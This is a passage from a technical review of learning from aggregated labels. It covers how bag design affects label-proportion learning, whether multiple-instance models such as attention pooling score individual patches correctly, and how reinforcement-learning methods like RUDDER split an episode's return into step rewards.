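In the first row, every instance gets a label within 0.05 of its own expected label. In the last row, all four instances get the same label even though their expected labels differ. Random bags fall between these extremes, but large ones are close to the last row because their mean labels are all near the population average.

Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni prove that, for linear regression with the instance-level loss, the error in the weights is at most a constant times

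$$\sum_{\text{bags}}\;\sum_{i \in \text{bag}} (\tilde y_i - \mu)^2 + \sigma^2\min(m,d),$$

where $\tilde y_i$ is the expected label of instance $i$, $\mu$ is the average of these expected labels in its bag, $m$ is the number of bags and $d$ the number of features. If there are at least as many bags as features, the second term is the same for every grouping. What remains is to make the first term small while keeping at least $k$ instances in each bag. This is a clustering problem on a line, and some best solution always consists of unbroken runs of the sorted values. A standard algorithm therefore finds the best bags in time of order $nk + n\log n$ for $n$ instances. The same goal applies to logistic regression if there are enough bags.

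Their theorems for linear regression show that if the bags follow the correct order of the labels, the error shrinks to zero as the data grow, because each bag covers an ever narrower range of labels. If the bags do not depend on the data, as with random bags of size $k$, the squared error of the weights stays above about $(1-1/k)^2$ times their squared length, however many instances there are. With bags of 10, that is 81% of the squared length.

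### PriorBoost

Sorting instances by their expected labels requires knowing those labels, which is what the learner is trying to find out. PriorBoost gets around this by working in rounds:

1. Split the unlabelled instances into $T$ equal parts.
2. Divide the first part into random bags, obtain their mean labels, and train a model with the instance-level loss.
3. Use the model to predict the label of every instance in the next part.
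4. Sort these instances by prediction and cut the sorted list into bags of at least $k$.
5. Obtain the mean labels of the new bags and train a new model on them alone.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no parts are left, and return the last model.

Each instance is in exactly one bag, and the learner never sees an individual label. Someone who holds the labels has to answer requests for bag averages in every round, so the method cannot use a data set with fixed bags.

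The loop can start from random bags because sorting requires only the right order. The first model's predictions are too close together by about a factor of $k$, but their order is roughly correct if the first part is large enough. Predictions from another source, such as a model trained on public data, can replace the random start. One theorem bounds the damage from an imperfect order, but the evidence that the rounds lead to a good order comes only from experiments.

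In the main experiment, Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni generated about a million instances with 8 features and used them in 256 rounds of 4,096. For every bag size from 2 to 64, PriorBoost ended with the same test error as training on individual labels. Training in a single round on random bags of all the data did worse as the bags grew. Another version, which trained each new model on all the bags so far, improved more slowly and ended with a higher error because the poor bags from early rounds stayed in its training set. A test with yes-or-no labels gave similar results, although the learner saw only each bag's mean rounded to 0 or 1.

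These are easy conditions for PriorBoost because the data came from a linear model and 4,096 instances are plenty for estimating 8 weights. If the first model could not rank instances better than chance, the second round's bags would be no better than random ones.

With Laplace noise on the mean labels, PriorBoost also satisfies label differential privacy. Larger bags improved its predictions at every privacy budget from 0.01 to 100, but worsened predictions from random bags. With bags of 64, PriorBoost predicted almost as well at a budget of 0.3 as without noise. In a second experiment with 64 features and a budget of 1, the best bag size grew with the number of instances.

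Without noise, sorted bags protect labels poorly. Javanmard, Fahrbach and Mirrokni note that a minimum bag size gives *k-anonymity*, in which at least $k$ people share each published response. But if labels are 0 or 1 and a bag's mean is 1, the mean reveals every label in the bag. PriorBoost tries to make bags as uniform as possible, which helps learning but also makes a person's label easier to guess.

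### Bags for the bag-level loss

Sorting by label is a bad idea with the bag-level loss. A linear model trained with this loss uses only each bag's average features and average label, so the average features have to vary in every direction for the learner to find all the weights. Suppose only the first of two independent features affects the label. Sorting by label gives the bags very different averages on the first feature but almost the same average on the second, so the data contain little evidence that the second feature's weight is zero.

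Agarwal, Makhija and colleagues (2024), in *Aggregating Data for Optimal and Private Learning*, prove an error bound for the bag-level loss that depends on how evenly the bag averages spread across directions. The bound does not involve the labels, so a designer can form good bags without knowing or predicting any. They tested three groupings on 50,000 simulated instances with 32 features. The table gives the squared error of the learned weights:

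| Grouping | Bags of 10 | Bags of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar features | 0.0082 | 0.0392 |
| Random | 0.0099 | 0.0423 |
| Similar labels | 0.0458 | 0.0629 |

Grouping by label clearly did worst. The advantage of similar features over random bags is smaller than the standard deviation between runs.

They also tried the instance-level loss with the label of one random member of each bag in place of the mean. All three groupings had similar errors, from 0.007 to 0.009 in bags of 10. This is hard to reconcile with the theory behind PriorBoost, which predicts a large error for random bags, so the sizes of these errors call for some caution.

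If the designer groups people by their actual labels, a person's bag reveals something about their label. Agarwal and colleagues therefore add noise both to the labels before grouping and to the published values. Grouping by features avoids the extra step of adding noise before grouping.

### Bags that share a feature value

A bag can also consist of everyone who shares a feature value, such as all residents of one city. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Aggregated Data*, call these *curated bags* and prove that, for some models, training on them loses nothing compared with training on individual labels.

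Consider a model that predicts clicks on an ad by adding up one score for each feature of a person and turning the total into a probability. Let $u$ be the score for living in Leeds. To improve $u$ by gradient descent, the learner needs the derivative of the log loss $\ell_i$ over all the people $i$ in the data, which is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}\sum_i \ell_i = \sum_{i \in \text{Leeds}} \hat p_i - \sum_{i \in \text{Leeds}} y_i.$$

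The learner can compute the predicted probabilities $\hat p_i$ from the features, and the only label information it needs is the total number of clicks in Leeds. Curated bags give such totals exactly, whereas the mean map has to estimate them.

Every feature in the model needs its own set of bags. For example, one set groups people by city and another by age, and each person is in one bag of each set. The result also holds for squared error and for models that add up several small neural networks, as long as each network has a set of bags that groups people by all the features it uses. A network that uses city and age together needs bags of people who share both, so the method can't learn an arbitrary interaction between features from bags that group by each one separately.

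Chen and colleagues tested this on 41 million records of ad views from Criteo. They chose pairs of feature columns, then formed bags and trained a small network for each pair. The test error was the same as when the model was trained on individual labels, as the theorem predicts. Random bags gave higher errors, which increased with bag size. That comparison favours curated bags, because each record contributes to one label for every pair of columns, while the test with random bags used one grouping at a time and a different network.

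Overlapping bags also create a privacy risk. If a platform reports 40 clicks for a whole city and 40 for its residents under 90, anyone who sees both counts can tell that the city's only 95-year-old did not click, even though neither bag is small. Chen and colleagues suggest adding noise or removing small bags, but in this example only noise would help.

### What a designer of episode scores can choose

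Someone who scores episodes can often choose how many steps each score covers. For example, a rater watching recordings of a self-driving car could judge the whole trip, each minute, or each manoeuvre. In *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) studied how this choice affects an agent that learns while it acts. They divided each episode of $H$ steps into $m$ equal segments and measured *regret*, which is how much less total reward the agent earns during learning than the best policy would.

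The effect depends on the kind of score. If raters give only a thumbs up or down, long segments can make learning extremely slow. In the model, the chance of a thumbs up is $1/(1+e^{-R})$ for a segment with total reward $R$. Totals of 0 and 1 get a thumbs up 50% and 73% of the time, but totals of 5 and 6 get one 99.3% and 99.8% of the time, so the ratings hardly distinguish good segments from slightly better ones. If each step's reward is at most $r_{\max}$ in size, the regret bound contains the factor

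$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right).$$

For episodes of 100 steps with $r_{\max} = 0.1$, this factor is 148 with one segment and 2.7 with five. Du and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a factor nearly this large.

If the rater reports the sum of the rewards in each segment, the number of segments has little effect on regret. Regret depends on an episode's total reward, not on the accuracy of single-step rewards, so this is consistent with the large loss of accuracy from large random bags. When an agent repeats a plan, one noisy total is as informative about the plan's value as many noisy parts, because the noise in the parts adds up to the noise in the total.

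*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends both results to problems with too many states to list. For thumbs-up ratings, it also lets the learner choose where to cut the episode after seeing it, but before seeing any ratings. Each segment adds a term to the regret bound that grows exponentially with the segment's length. With 100 steps and $r_{\max} = 0.1$, these terms add up to 57 for four segments of 25 steps, but to 1,114 for three segments of 10 steps and one of 70. Equal segments therefore give the best bound. Whether cutting according to the episode's content could do better is an open question.

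A designer can also choose which steps share a score, even if they come from different episodes. In *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022) showed raters a map with similar states close together. The raters circled groups of states that seemed about equally good and ranked the groups. The rankings trained a reward model, which helped to draw the next map, much as each PriorBoost model helps to form the next bags. On two simulated tasks, comparing states one pair at a time took about 2.5 and 7 times as much human time as this method, although most of the raters were simulated.

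The results on bag design suggest further rules for scoring episodes, but these are inferences, since the theorems assume independent instances. If every step is labeled with its segment's score, each segment should contain steps of similar value. Cutting where a robot stops searching and starts lifting would then be better than cutting in the middle of the lift. If the learner instead fits step rewards that add up to the segment's score, the segments should contain different mixtures of steps, so that the learner can infer the value of each kind of step from the totals.

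The environment and the policy limit these choices because they determine which steps occur and in what order. Some scores, such as the result of a chess game, also exist only at the end. A rater can judge a position halfway through, but that judgment is a new opinion, not part of the result. Where intermediate scores are possible, cutting an episode between two steps that always occur together can separate their contributions, which no number of additional whole-episode scores can do.

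## Whether models trained on bags score instances correctly (2018 to 2026)

A hospital with an archive of diagnosed slides can't choose how its patches are grouped, and it often has only more slide labels to check a model against. A model can predict those labels correctly and still score patches wrongly. It may detect one telltale patch in each tumour and miss the rest. It may respond to inflamed tissue around tumours. Or it may score each patch partly by its neighbours and so give high scores to healthy patches in a diseased slide.

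Attention pooling, which averages instance embeddings with learned weights, can be perfect on bags and still rank the instances backwards. Take bags of five patches, and let the embedding be a single number, 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue. Suppose the attention network favours healthy patches by a factor of $e^3 \approx 20$. A bag with one tumour patch then has the weighted average

$$z = \frac{1}{1 + 4e^3} \approx 0.012.$$

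$z$ is exactly 0 when a bag has no tumour patch, and it increases with the number of tumour patches. A classifier that calls a bag positive when $z > 0.006$ therefore labels every bag correctly. Yet the attention map gives each healthy patch a weight of about 0.25 and the tumour patch 0.01.

### Unit tests for the any-positive rule

In software engineering, a unit test checks one required behaviour of a program. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, built such tests for multiple-instance models out of artificial bags. Each instance has 16 features. Background instances, with values scattered around 0, occur in all bags. Positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, whose values are either more widely scattered or centred on 1. A "poison" instance, with all its values near −10, changes sides between training and testing:

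| | Negative bags | Positive bags |
|---|---|---|
| Training | background and poison | background and positives |
| Test | background | background, positives and poison |

A model can separate the training bags by finding the positive instances or by checking that the poison is missing. The second way is easier but breaks the any-positive rule, under which no instance can make a bag negative. Taking the maximum of the instance scores prevents a model from learning the second way, because adding an instance never lowers a maximum. But if a model averages embeddings, its final classifier may count the poison's embedding as evidence against a positive label. The model's AUC then falls from 1 on the training bags to 0 on the test bags.

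| Model | Training AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| mi-Net (maximum of instance scores) | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| CausalMIL (infers a label for each instance) | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| MI-Net (pooled embeddings) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Attention pooling | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| GNN-MIL (graph network) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| TransMIL (transformer) | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Hopfield network | 0.495 | 0.488 |

Wang and colleagues had preferred MI-Net, the embedding-space network, for its accuracy on bags. Raff and Holt conclude that none of the last five models respects the any-positive rule. Their evidence about the Hopfield network is weak, because that network never learned the training bags and so can't have learned the shortcut.

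Passing the test is weak evidence that a method's design enforces the rule, because a method without such a design also passes, with an AUC of 0.998. That method gives each instance its bag's label and otherwise ignores the bags.

In two more tests, a positive bag must contain two different kinds of instance. The first adds the poison again. In the second, negative training bags hold one or two copies of a single kind, while negative test bags hold 35 to 40, so any model that only counts relevant instances gets them wrong. Attention pooling scores 1.000 on the first test and 0.477 on the second, while TransMIL scores 0.000 and 1.000. mi-Net scores 0.000 on the first, as one might expect, since its maximum depends on a single instance. No deep model does well on all three tests, so a design that avoids one shortcut may still learn another.

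These AUCs are for bags. A model that classifies bags by whether poison is absent doesn't need to recognise positive instances, so its instance scores can't be trusted.

### Where the instances are combined

Jang and Kwon (2024), in *Are Multiple Instance Learning Algorithms Learnable for Instances?*, trace the failures to the point in the network where information from different instances mixes. They call a model learnable for instances if the lowest possible bag risk is a weighted sum of the lowest possible risks of the separate instances:

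$$\inf_h R_{\text{bag}}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \inf_{h_i} R_i(h_i), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1.$$

(For independent instances they use a plain sum.) From this they derive a more practical requirement: information from outside an instance must not allow predictions about it that its own features could not produce. Let $f$ turn an instance into an embedding, $p$ turn an embedding into a prediction, and $a_i$ be an attention weight computed from the whole bag. Their verdicts on five designs are:

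| Pooling | Bag prediction | Learnable if instances are independent | Learnable in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | maximum or mean of $p(f(x_i))$ | yes | no |
| Embedding | $p(\text{maximum or mean of } f(x_i))$ | no | no |
| Attention | $p\big(\sum_i a_i f(x_i)\big)$ | no | no |
| Additive | $\sum_i p\big(a_i f(x_i)\big)$ | no | no |
| Conjunctive | $\sum_i a_i\, p\big(f(x_i)\big)$ | yes | yes |

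The last two rows differ only in the position of $a_i$. In additive pooling, the weight changes the embedding before the prediction, so the same patch can get different predictions in different slides. In conjunctive pooling, the prediction depends only on the patch, and the weight determines how much that prediction counts.

Jang and Kwon tested this on bags of ten handwritten digits whose labels depend on combinations. One class requires both a 3 and a 5, for example, and another a 1 without a 7. The table gives the AUC for bags and for single digits:

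| Model | Bags | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.962 | 0.537 |
| Attention pooling | 0.952 | 0.732 |
| Additive pooling | 0.918 | 0.809 |
| Conjunctive pooling | 0.946 | 0.952 |

The best model for bags is barely better than chance on instances. Conjunctive pooling ranks instances very well but classifies them less well. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, is 0.64 for instances and 0.79 for bags.

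They also examined time series, where a model may need to know the position of each instance. A recurrent network, which reads the series in order, raised a measure of instance ranking from 0.68 to 0.71 when they used it only to compute the attention weights. Using it for the predictions lowered the measure to 0.52, because each prediction then also reflected earlier points.

The theorems are less convincing than the experiments. Jang and Kwon define an instance's risk by comparing its prediction with the *bag's* label, so in a positive bag with one positive and nine negatives, a perfect instance classifier would count as wrong nine times. Conjunctive pooling stops a patch's score from changing with its neighbours, but the score can still be wrong, and no pooling design can solve the spoon problem. If every photograph with a spoon also shows a fork, a conjunctive model can give forks all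 the weight and a score of 1, give spoons a score of 0, and still label every photograph correctly.

### Additive scores

*Additive MIL* (Javed, Juyal and colleagues, 2022) proposes additive pooling to address practical problems with attention maps. Attention weights have no sign, so a patch that is evidence against cancer can look as important as one that is evidence for it. The weights also don't distinguish between classes or reflect what the final classifier does with the weighted embeddings. Additive pooling applies the classifier to each weighted embedding separately and adds up the results. Every patch gets a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores sum exactly to the model's output before its conversion to a probability.

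They tested the scores on CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides used to test detection of spreading breast cancer. A pathologist outlined the cancer in the test slides. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), roughly the share of flagged patches that are really cancer, averaged over cut-offs from strict to loose. A random ranking scores about the overall share of cancer patches, which is small because the tumours often cover less than 1% of a slide. Additive scores reached an AUPRC of 0.42, compared with 0.36 for attention weights from the same model. In classifying whole slides, the additive model had an AUC of 0.846, compared with 0.750 for ordinary attention pooling, and the two were nearly equal on lung and kidney cancers.

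The scores also help find mistakes. When the model misclassified a healthy slide as cancerous, Javed and colleagues used the additive map to trace the error to germinal centres, which are normal structures in lymph nodes. They found the same cause in several other slides.

They also claim that each score is proportional to the instance's *Shapley value*, its average effect on the output over every order in which the instances could join the bag. Jang and Kwon dispute the proof because it treats the weighted embedding as if it belonged to one instance alone. A small example supports their objection. Suppose the classifier is linear and two patches have attention weights of ½ and would score 4 and 0 at full weight. Their contributions are 2 and 0, for a total of 2. Deleting the second patch gives the first the full weight and doubles the total to 4, even though the second patch's contribution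 was scored as 0.

### Checks against pathologists' annotations

Chraki, Marza and colleagues (2026), in *CAR-MIL*, compared many more models on CAMELYON16, using a network pretrained on pathology images to produce the embeddings:

| Model | Slides (AUC) | Patches (AUPRC) |
|---|---|---|
| TransMIL | 0.999 | 0.282 |
| CAR-MIL | 0.999 | 0.948 |
| CLAM | 0.997 | 0.944 |
| DSMIL | 0.989 | 0.806 |
| Attention pooling | 0.987 | 0.932 |
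| Additive pooling | 0.982 | 0.934 |

TransMIL has by far the worst patch scores, even though it ties for the best slide accuracy. The method for extracting these scores may be partly responsible, because it has to merge the transformer's several layers of attention into one map.

Ordinary attention pooling does very well here, although it failed Raff and Holt's first test completely and Jang and Kwon class it as not learnable. The theory and the unit test show that a design can produce wrong instance scores, but not that it will on a given data set. The additive design has no measurable advantage in this comparison. Better embeddings probably explain much of the rise from 0.42 in Javed and colleagues' study to 0.93 here, though the two studies also prepared their slides differently.

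CAMELYON16 is a favourable case because its labels follow the any-positive rule and tumour tissue looks different from healthy tissue. On BRACS, a set of breast slides with several grades of abnormality, *SGPMIL* (2025) reports that the attention scores of three models, including ordinary attention pooling and CLAM, locate the annotated regions no better than chance.

Chraki and colleagues also used artificial bags of digits in which the true role of each instance is known. The bags fall into four classes, depending on whether they hold an 8, a 9, both or neither. Attention pooling classified the bags with an AUC of 0.991 and found the digits that supported the label with an AUPRC of 0.87. When the task also included finding digits that were evidence against the label, the average AUPRC fell to 0.53. Their method finds this contrary evidence by training a second set of attention weights that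 must stay close to the first but change the prediction. This raised the average to 0.90. The method helped TransMIL much less on the cancer slides, where the AUPRC rose only from 0.28 to 0.33.

### Removing instances

Expert annotations are expensive, so many researchers instead remove instances and measure how the model's output changes. In *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026) delete patches from the highest score down, then from the lowest score up, and measure the area between the two output curves. A large area means the scores identify the patches the model uses. Across ten pathology data sets and three types of model, attention maps failed to reflect the model's behaviour in almost all cases.

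The backwards attention model from the start of this section would fail too. Deleting its four most attended patches one by one raises $z$ from 0.012 to 0.016, 0.024, 0.047 and finally 1, so the evidence for a tumour grows as the supposedly important patches are removed.

The simplest method in the comparison, which was also one of the best, gives the model a bag containing a single patch and uses the output as the patch's score. In the backwards model, this correctly gives 1 for a tumour patch and 0 for a healthy one. But *xMIL* (2024) objects that such methods can disregard interactions between instances. For example, if a class requires both a 3 and a 5, neither digit alone is evidence for it.

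Deleting patches one at a time can also mislead. Under the any-positive rule, removing one of ten tumour patches should not change the prediction, so each of the ten looks unimportant. Deleting patches cumulatively avoids this problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) describes an insertion test that also avoids it, by starting from an empty image and restoring the highest-scoring patches first.

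Removal tests can show that scores are faithful to a model, but the model itself may be wrong. If it relies on forks, a faithful map will highlight forks. Combined with medical knowledge, though, such tests can expose errors. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* used edits to whole-slide patches to show that attention models trained to detect breast cancer metastases may overlook small tumours and can be misled by non-tumour tissue.

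### What to test before relying on instance scores

Researchers can check instance scores directly only against labelled instances, but many studies do without them. In *Spatial Blindness in Whole-Slide Multiple Instance Learning* (2026), for example, pathologists found the attention maps consistent with tumour regions, but the paper presents this as qualitative evidence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends attention maps for quick visual checks and advises confirming the findings with expert annotations or more detailed methods.

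The labelled set can be fairly small. If a model makes no mistakes on 300 instances drawn at random, its error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence. The instances should come from many bags, because a model tends to get neighbouring patches right or wrong together. When positives are rare, the sample also needs extra positives. If 1% of patches were cancerous, 300 random patches would contain only about three cancerous ones. Under the any-positive rule, every instance in a negative bag is already known to be negative, so experts should label instances from positive bags. The negatives in positive bags are the most informative, because a model that relies on context or accompanying cues will score them too high.

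Evaluations should use removal tests as well as labels. The tests can show that scores matching the labels have little to do with the model's prediction. When that happens, a good map is not evidence that the prediction depends on the right tissue.

Recombining bags can expose some shortcuts without new labels. Under the any-positive rule, a positive bag must stay positive when it gains instances from a negative bag. Researchers can therefore apply Raff and Holt's idea to real data by copying patches from healthy slides into cancerous ones and counting how often the prediction changes. The slides should come from the same scanner, because colour differences could also change the prediction.

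This mixing can't expose the fork shortcut, because all the forks are in positive bags. To expose it, someone has to identify a fork, cut it out and place it in a photograph without a spoon. The steps of an episode are harder to recombine, since a move copied from one chess game may be illegal in another or have a different effect.

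## Splitting an episode's return into step rewards (2018 to 2025)

Researchers who split returns into step rewards have mostly measured how fast agents learn from those rewards and have seldom checked whether the rewards are correct.

### Why a late reward slows learning

Many agents learn *action values*. The value of an action in a given state is the total reward the agent would receive on average if it took that action and then followed its policy until the episode ends. The two basic ways to estimate this value both become slow when the only reward comes at the end.

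*Temporal-difference learning* moves the estimate for each step towards the reward just received plus the estimate for the next step. Suppose a four-step episode always gives a single reward of 1, at the end, all estimates start at 0, and each update closes 10% of the gap. After the first episode, only step 4 has a nonzero estimate, 0.1. Step 3 reaches 0.01 in the second episode, step 2 reaches 0.001 in the third, and step 1 reaches 0.0001 in the fourth. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates needed to correct such estimates can grow exponentially with the delay.

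*Monte Carlo learning* averages the complete returns that followed an action. It doesn't have to pass reward information back step by step, but each return also includes the effects of everything that happened later. If 100 later steps each add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the return has a standard deviation of 10. To measure a difference of 1 between two actions with a standard error of 0.5, the agent has to try each action in about 800 episodes.

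### What a redistributed reward must preserve

Moving the reward to earlier steps can help only if the best policy stays the best. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that it does if each episode's total reward stays the same. A policy's expected return is an average over episodes, so it doesn't change either. The total can be split among the steps in any way, so a return of 2 over four steps can become 1, 0, 0, 1 or 5, −1, −1, −1.

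Weaker conditions are also enough. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. Adding a constant to every step's reward doesn't either if all episodes have the same length, but otherwise an agent can gain by making episodes longer or shorter. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, use the condition that the new action values differ from the true ones by an amount that depends only on the state. An agent compares actions within one state, so this offset cancels.

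Leaving the whole return at the end of the episode satisfies all of these conditions, so they don't ensure fast learning. Arjona-Medina and colleagues therefore call a redistribution *optimal* if, at every step, the expected sum of all later rewards is zero. An action's consequences then show up in its immediate reward.

### RUDDER

Their method, also called RUDDER, trains a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of the episode so far. After each step $h$, the network predicts the return of the whole episode. If $g_h$ is this prediction and $g_0 = 0$, the step's reward is

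$$\hat r_h = g_h - g_{h-1}.$$

Take a robot that earns 1 for delivering a parcel and nothing otherwise:

| Step | Predicted return after the step | Step reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Enters the storeroom | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2. Picks up the parcel | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 3. Takes a wrong turn | 0.60 | −0.20 |
| 4. Delivers the parcel | 0.95 | 0.35 |

The rewards add up to the last prediction, 0.95, because the earlier predictions cancel. RUDDER adds the remaining 0.05 as a correction at the end, so the total matches the true return. The wrong turn gets a negative reward even though the episode succeeded.

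Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that a redistribution of this form is optimal exactly when the expected reward of each step equals the change in action value since the previous step. The agent can then learn action values, up to an offset that depends only on the state, by averaging immediate rewards. These values are specific to one policy, so the network has to keep learning as the policy improves.

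RUDDER's rewards measure how much each step changes the expected return, not the step's hidden reward. Picking up the parcel earns nothing in the original task, but RUDDER gives it 0.30 because it raises the robot's expected return by that amount. The 0.30 would be wrong as an instance label, but it is more useful for training than the correct label, 0.

Like the last prefix of a solution, the final state often determines the outcome, so a network could predict the return from that state alone, such as a parcel on the doorstep. RUDDER counters this by requiring a prediction after every step and by giving the network the differences between consecutive states. A network without memory would have to predict the return separately from each state, and its errors would change between steps and turn into false rewards. A recurrent network's consecutive predictions share most of their errors, which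 largely cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues tested RUDDER on three small artificial tasks. In one, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid, but only the first two affect the total reward. Moving up and then right gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at the end, while any other start gives 50 immediately. On each task, RUDDER learned significantly faster than all the other methods tested, and its lead over temporal-difference learning grew exponentially with the reward delay.

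The results on 52 Atari video games are less clear. The same learning algorithm had a higher final score with RUDDER in 29 games and without it in 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It learned faster with RUDDER in 32 games. The gains were considerable in four games that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards, including *Bowling*, where the points come long after the throw. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that RUDDER may not help when rewards are prompt, because training the network takes extra time. They also acknowledge that the network has trouble with very long episodes.

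### Fitting the sum directly

A simpler approach is to look for step rewards that add up to the observed returns. Suppose an episode with three steps of type A and one of type B has return 5, and an episode with one A and three Bs has return 7. Then $3a + b = 5$ and $a + 3b = 7$, so $a = 1$ and $b = 2$.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, do this by least squares. Let $D$ be a table with one row per episode that counts how often each combination of state and action occurs, and let $R$ be the list of returns. The estimated rewards are

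$$\hat r = (D^\top D + \lambda I)^{-1} D^\top R,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and the small positive number $\lambda$ makes the inverse exist even if the episodes don't separate all the combinations. Efroni and colleagues build on this estimate to design agents whose regret grows only as the square root of the number of episodes.

With too many states to list, a neural network can predict each step's reward instead. Training then minimises

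$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat r(s_h,a_h)\right)^2\right].$$

Apart from a constant factor, this is the bag-level loss with the episode as the bag, and Early and colleagues used the same loss.

Least squares and RUDDER solve different problems. If only the delivery earns a reward, a least-squares model can correctly assign 1 to the delivery and 0 to the pick-up, but this leaves the reward as late as before. Least squares helps most when the true rewards come promptly but the learner observes only their sum, as when a robot earns a small reward for every metre it runs but observes only the episode's total.

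### Giving every step the average return

Gangwani, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Learning Guidance Rewards with Trajectory-space Smoothing*, do without a reward model. They give each step the average return of the past episodes that contain it:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \mid (s,a) \text{ occurs in the episode}\big].$$

This amounts to *uniform redistribution*, in which all steps of an episode get an equal share of its return. Their formula leaves out the division by $H$. If all episodes have the same length, this changes only the scale.

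In one of their examples, an agent chooses A or B and then C or D. The return is 3 for A followed by D and 1 for the other three combinations. If all four are equally common, A and D each get a reward of 2, while B and C each get 1. The agent therefore picks A and D, the combination with the highest return.

The averages can mislead if the data-collecting policy combines actions unevenly. Suppose the hidden rewards are 1 for A, 0 for B, 0 for C and 3 for D, and the old policy follows A with C 90% of the time and B with D 90% of the time. Episodes with A then have an average return of 1.3 and those with B 2.7, so B looks better. Least squares avoids this mistake by comparing episodes that share the same second action. The return is 4 for A then D and 3 for B then D, and it is 1 for A then C and 0 for B then C, so A is worth 1 more than B.

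Gangwani and colleagues concede that an unfavourable data-collecting policy could produce misleading rewards. They recompute the averages as the agent gathers new episodes, which should fix the problem in the example once the agent has tried A with D often enough.

In tasks with continuous movement, a step almost never occurs twice. Gangwani and colleagues simply store each step with its own episode's return, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and rely on the network that learns action values to average over similar steps. They tested this with MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which artificial bodies learn to move. The original tasks give a reward at every step, mainly for moving forward, but the researchers added these rewards up and revealed only the total at the end. The table shows the average return after training for two standard learning algorithms, SAC and TD3:

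| Training | Hopper (one leg) | HalfCheetah (two legs) |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 with the return at the end | 235 | −123 |
| SAC, passing rewards back 10 steps at a time | 626 | −42 |
| SAC, mixing short and long passes | 566 | −112 |
| TD3 with uniform redistribution | 2,981 | 6,844 |

This very crude division of the return helped, while passing the late reward back in larger jumps hardly did. Uniform redistribution also raised a simulated robot arm's score for inserting a peg into a hole from 104 to 160, compared with 90 for random movements. That score depends only on the peg's final distance from the hole, so it isn't a sum of natural step rewards.

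### Random subsequences

Full least squares has to process every step of an episode to use a single return. The MuJoCo tasks have up to 1,000 steps, and an Atari game of *Pong* can have more than 20,000. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, instead draw a random set $I$ of $K$ steps, scale up the sum of their predicted rewards and compare it with the return:

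$$\left(R - \frac{H}{K}\sum_{h \in I}\hat r(s_h,a_h)\right)^2.$$

Here $K$ is the number of sampled steps, while the bag size is still $H$. The scaled sum equals the full sum on average, but it varies with the choice of steps, and this variance adds to the expected squared error. Writing $L_K$ for the expected loss with $K$ sampled steps, Ren and colleagues prove that

$$L_K = L_H + \rho H^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)\big], \qquad \rho = \frac{H-K}{K(H-1)},$$

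where $L_H$ is the full least-squares loss and $\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)$ is the variance of the predicted rewards within an episode. As in the instance-level loss, this term penalises even correct differences. For a four-step episode with hidden rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the expected losses are:

| Sampled steps $K$ | $\rho$ | Loss of the correct rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 | Loss of 0.5 for every step |
|---|---|---|---|
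| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/9 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $K = 1$, the loss compares $H$ times a single predicted reward with the whole return. If all episodes have the same length and the model is flexible enough, the best prediction for a step is the average of $R/H$ over the episodes that contain it. This is uniform redistribution, which is also the instance-level loss because it copies the episode's mean reward onto every step. With $K = H$, the penalty vanishes, leaving the bag-level loss. Intermediate values of $K$ give the compromise that Javanmard, Chen and colleagues later studied for ordinary bags, with the same meaning of $\rho$.

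Ren and colleagues used $K = 64$ for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so $\rho$ is only about 0.015, but the penalty is still strong in long episodes. If steps were independent and data unlimited, minimising $L_K$ would shrink the differences between step rewards to a fraction $K/H$ of their true size, or 6.4% for 1,000 steps. Shrinking them all equally would not change the best policy in episodes of fixed length. But real steps depend on each other, so the penalty can distort some differences more than others, as uniform redistribution does with A and B.

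The choice of $K$ also affects how many returns are used in each update. Ren and colleagues processed 256 steps at a time, which allows 4 subsequences of 64 steps or 256 single steps. Raising $K$ brings the loss closer to the full sum, but each update then includes fewer episodes for the same amount of computation.

### Results on running robots and video games

On the MuJoCo tasks with hidden step rewards, randomized return decomposition generally learned faster and reached higher returns than uniform redistribution and RUDDER. Ren and colleagues averaged each method's results over 30 runs. They ran uniform redistribution with both its original settings and their own, so poor settings probably don't explain its lower returns.

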